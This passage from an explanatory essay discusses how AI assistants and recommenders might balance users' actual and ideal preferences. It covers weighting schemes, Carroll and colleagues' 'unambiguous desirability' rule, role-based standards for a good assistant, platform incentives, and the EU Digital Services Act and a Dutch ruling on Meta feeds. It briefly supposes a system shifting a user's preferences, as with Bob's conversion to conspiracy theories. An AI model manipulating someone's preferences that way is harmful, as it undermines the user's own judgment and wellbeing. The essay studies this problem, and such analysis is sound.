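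Setting w to 1 makes the current ideal a privileged reward, which can lead to an outcome the person hates. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one. But once he is a poet, he finds that he dislikes the life, and an assistant that still served his original ambition would encourage him to continue.

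Unambiguous desirability is the researchers' own proposal. It allows a system to influence someone only if the outcome scores at least as high as doing nothing would under every reward function she could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it looks for one that no other policy outscores under all of those reward functions. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, it requires different versions of a person to agree, and it has the same drawback. Bob before his conversion and Bob after it would disagree about the conspiracy theories, so the system could do nothing.

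A designer can't tell from the scores alone whether influence is legitimate either. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence could seem desirable in a different story with the same scores as Bob's. For instance, someone might resist a difficult subject at first and later be grateful for having learned it. The designer would also have to look at how the change came about, as Franklin and colleagues recommend.

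### A good assistant in place of a satisfied preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the premise, shared by all these rules, that a system should aim to satisfy preferences of some kind. In their view, preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons. Some values may also be incommensurable, so that no common scale can compare them. If our reader values both relaxation and understanding the world, there may be no correct exchange rate between the two, and any w would impose one.

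They propose aligning each AI system with normative standards that suit its social role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a relevant stake would negotiate and agree on these standards. They still think learning rewards suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

A model might balance actual and ideal preferences the way a good librarian does, without calculating a weighted average. She fetches the thriller a visitor asks for, mentions a history book if he has said he wants to read more history, and doesn't try to get him addicted to thrillers. Her professional standards also protect people outside the conversation, whom any mixture of one user's preferences leaves out.

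Role standards may be too general to settle a particular case. People who agree that an assistant should be helpful and honest may still disagree about whether it should order Alice's fast food. To decide, they would probably want to know how firmly she gave her earlier instruction and whether she has reconsidered it, which are facts about her preferences. The proposal therefore works better as a limit on what a system may do with preferences than as a way to avoid learning them. Negotiation could also favour the majority's idea of a good life, so a reader with unusual ideals might prefer a slider.

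### Who controls the weight

At present, a company can set w without persuading anyone that it is right. Franklin and colleagues observe that commercial recommenders serve the platform's interests by aiming for clicks, purchases and more time on the site. People in the news trial chose the ideal-preference article less often, although they said they would pay slightly more for the service. A company that sells advertising loses money when people read less, and it earns nothing when they feel better off unless they stay longer as customers. A subscription business has more reason to try a higher w. Either kind of company may fear that users will spend their free time on a rival's more tempting app.

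The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some control over recommender systems. Article 27 requires online platforms to set out the systems' main parameters in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must state which criteria matter most in deciding what a user sees, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing the parameters. A platform that offers several options must let users switch between them at any time, directly where the ranked items appear.

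Article 38 applies to very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that is not based on profiling. Under EU data protection law, profiling includes the automated use of personal data to predict someone's preferences or interests.

Neither article requires a company to consider ideal preferences. A platform can comply with Article 27 by explaining that it ranks posts mainly by predicted engagement, and it doesn't have to offer a slider for w. Predicting our reader's ideals from her data is profiling, just as predicting her clicks is, so the option in Article 38 lets her leave both kinds of feed, usually for something like a chronological list. That suits someone whose ideal is a feed that doesn't predict what she wants, but it doesn't help someone who wants better predictions.

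The design of the switch can matter as much as its existence. In October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled on an urgent claim by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram direct access to a feed without profiling, and to remember their choice. Until then, the apps had returned people to the profiled feed when they closed the app or moved to another section. Meta said it would appeal. A lasting setting preserves the decision a user made when she thought about her feed, so she does not have to decide again each time she opens the app, when she may be least inclined to resist.
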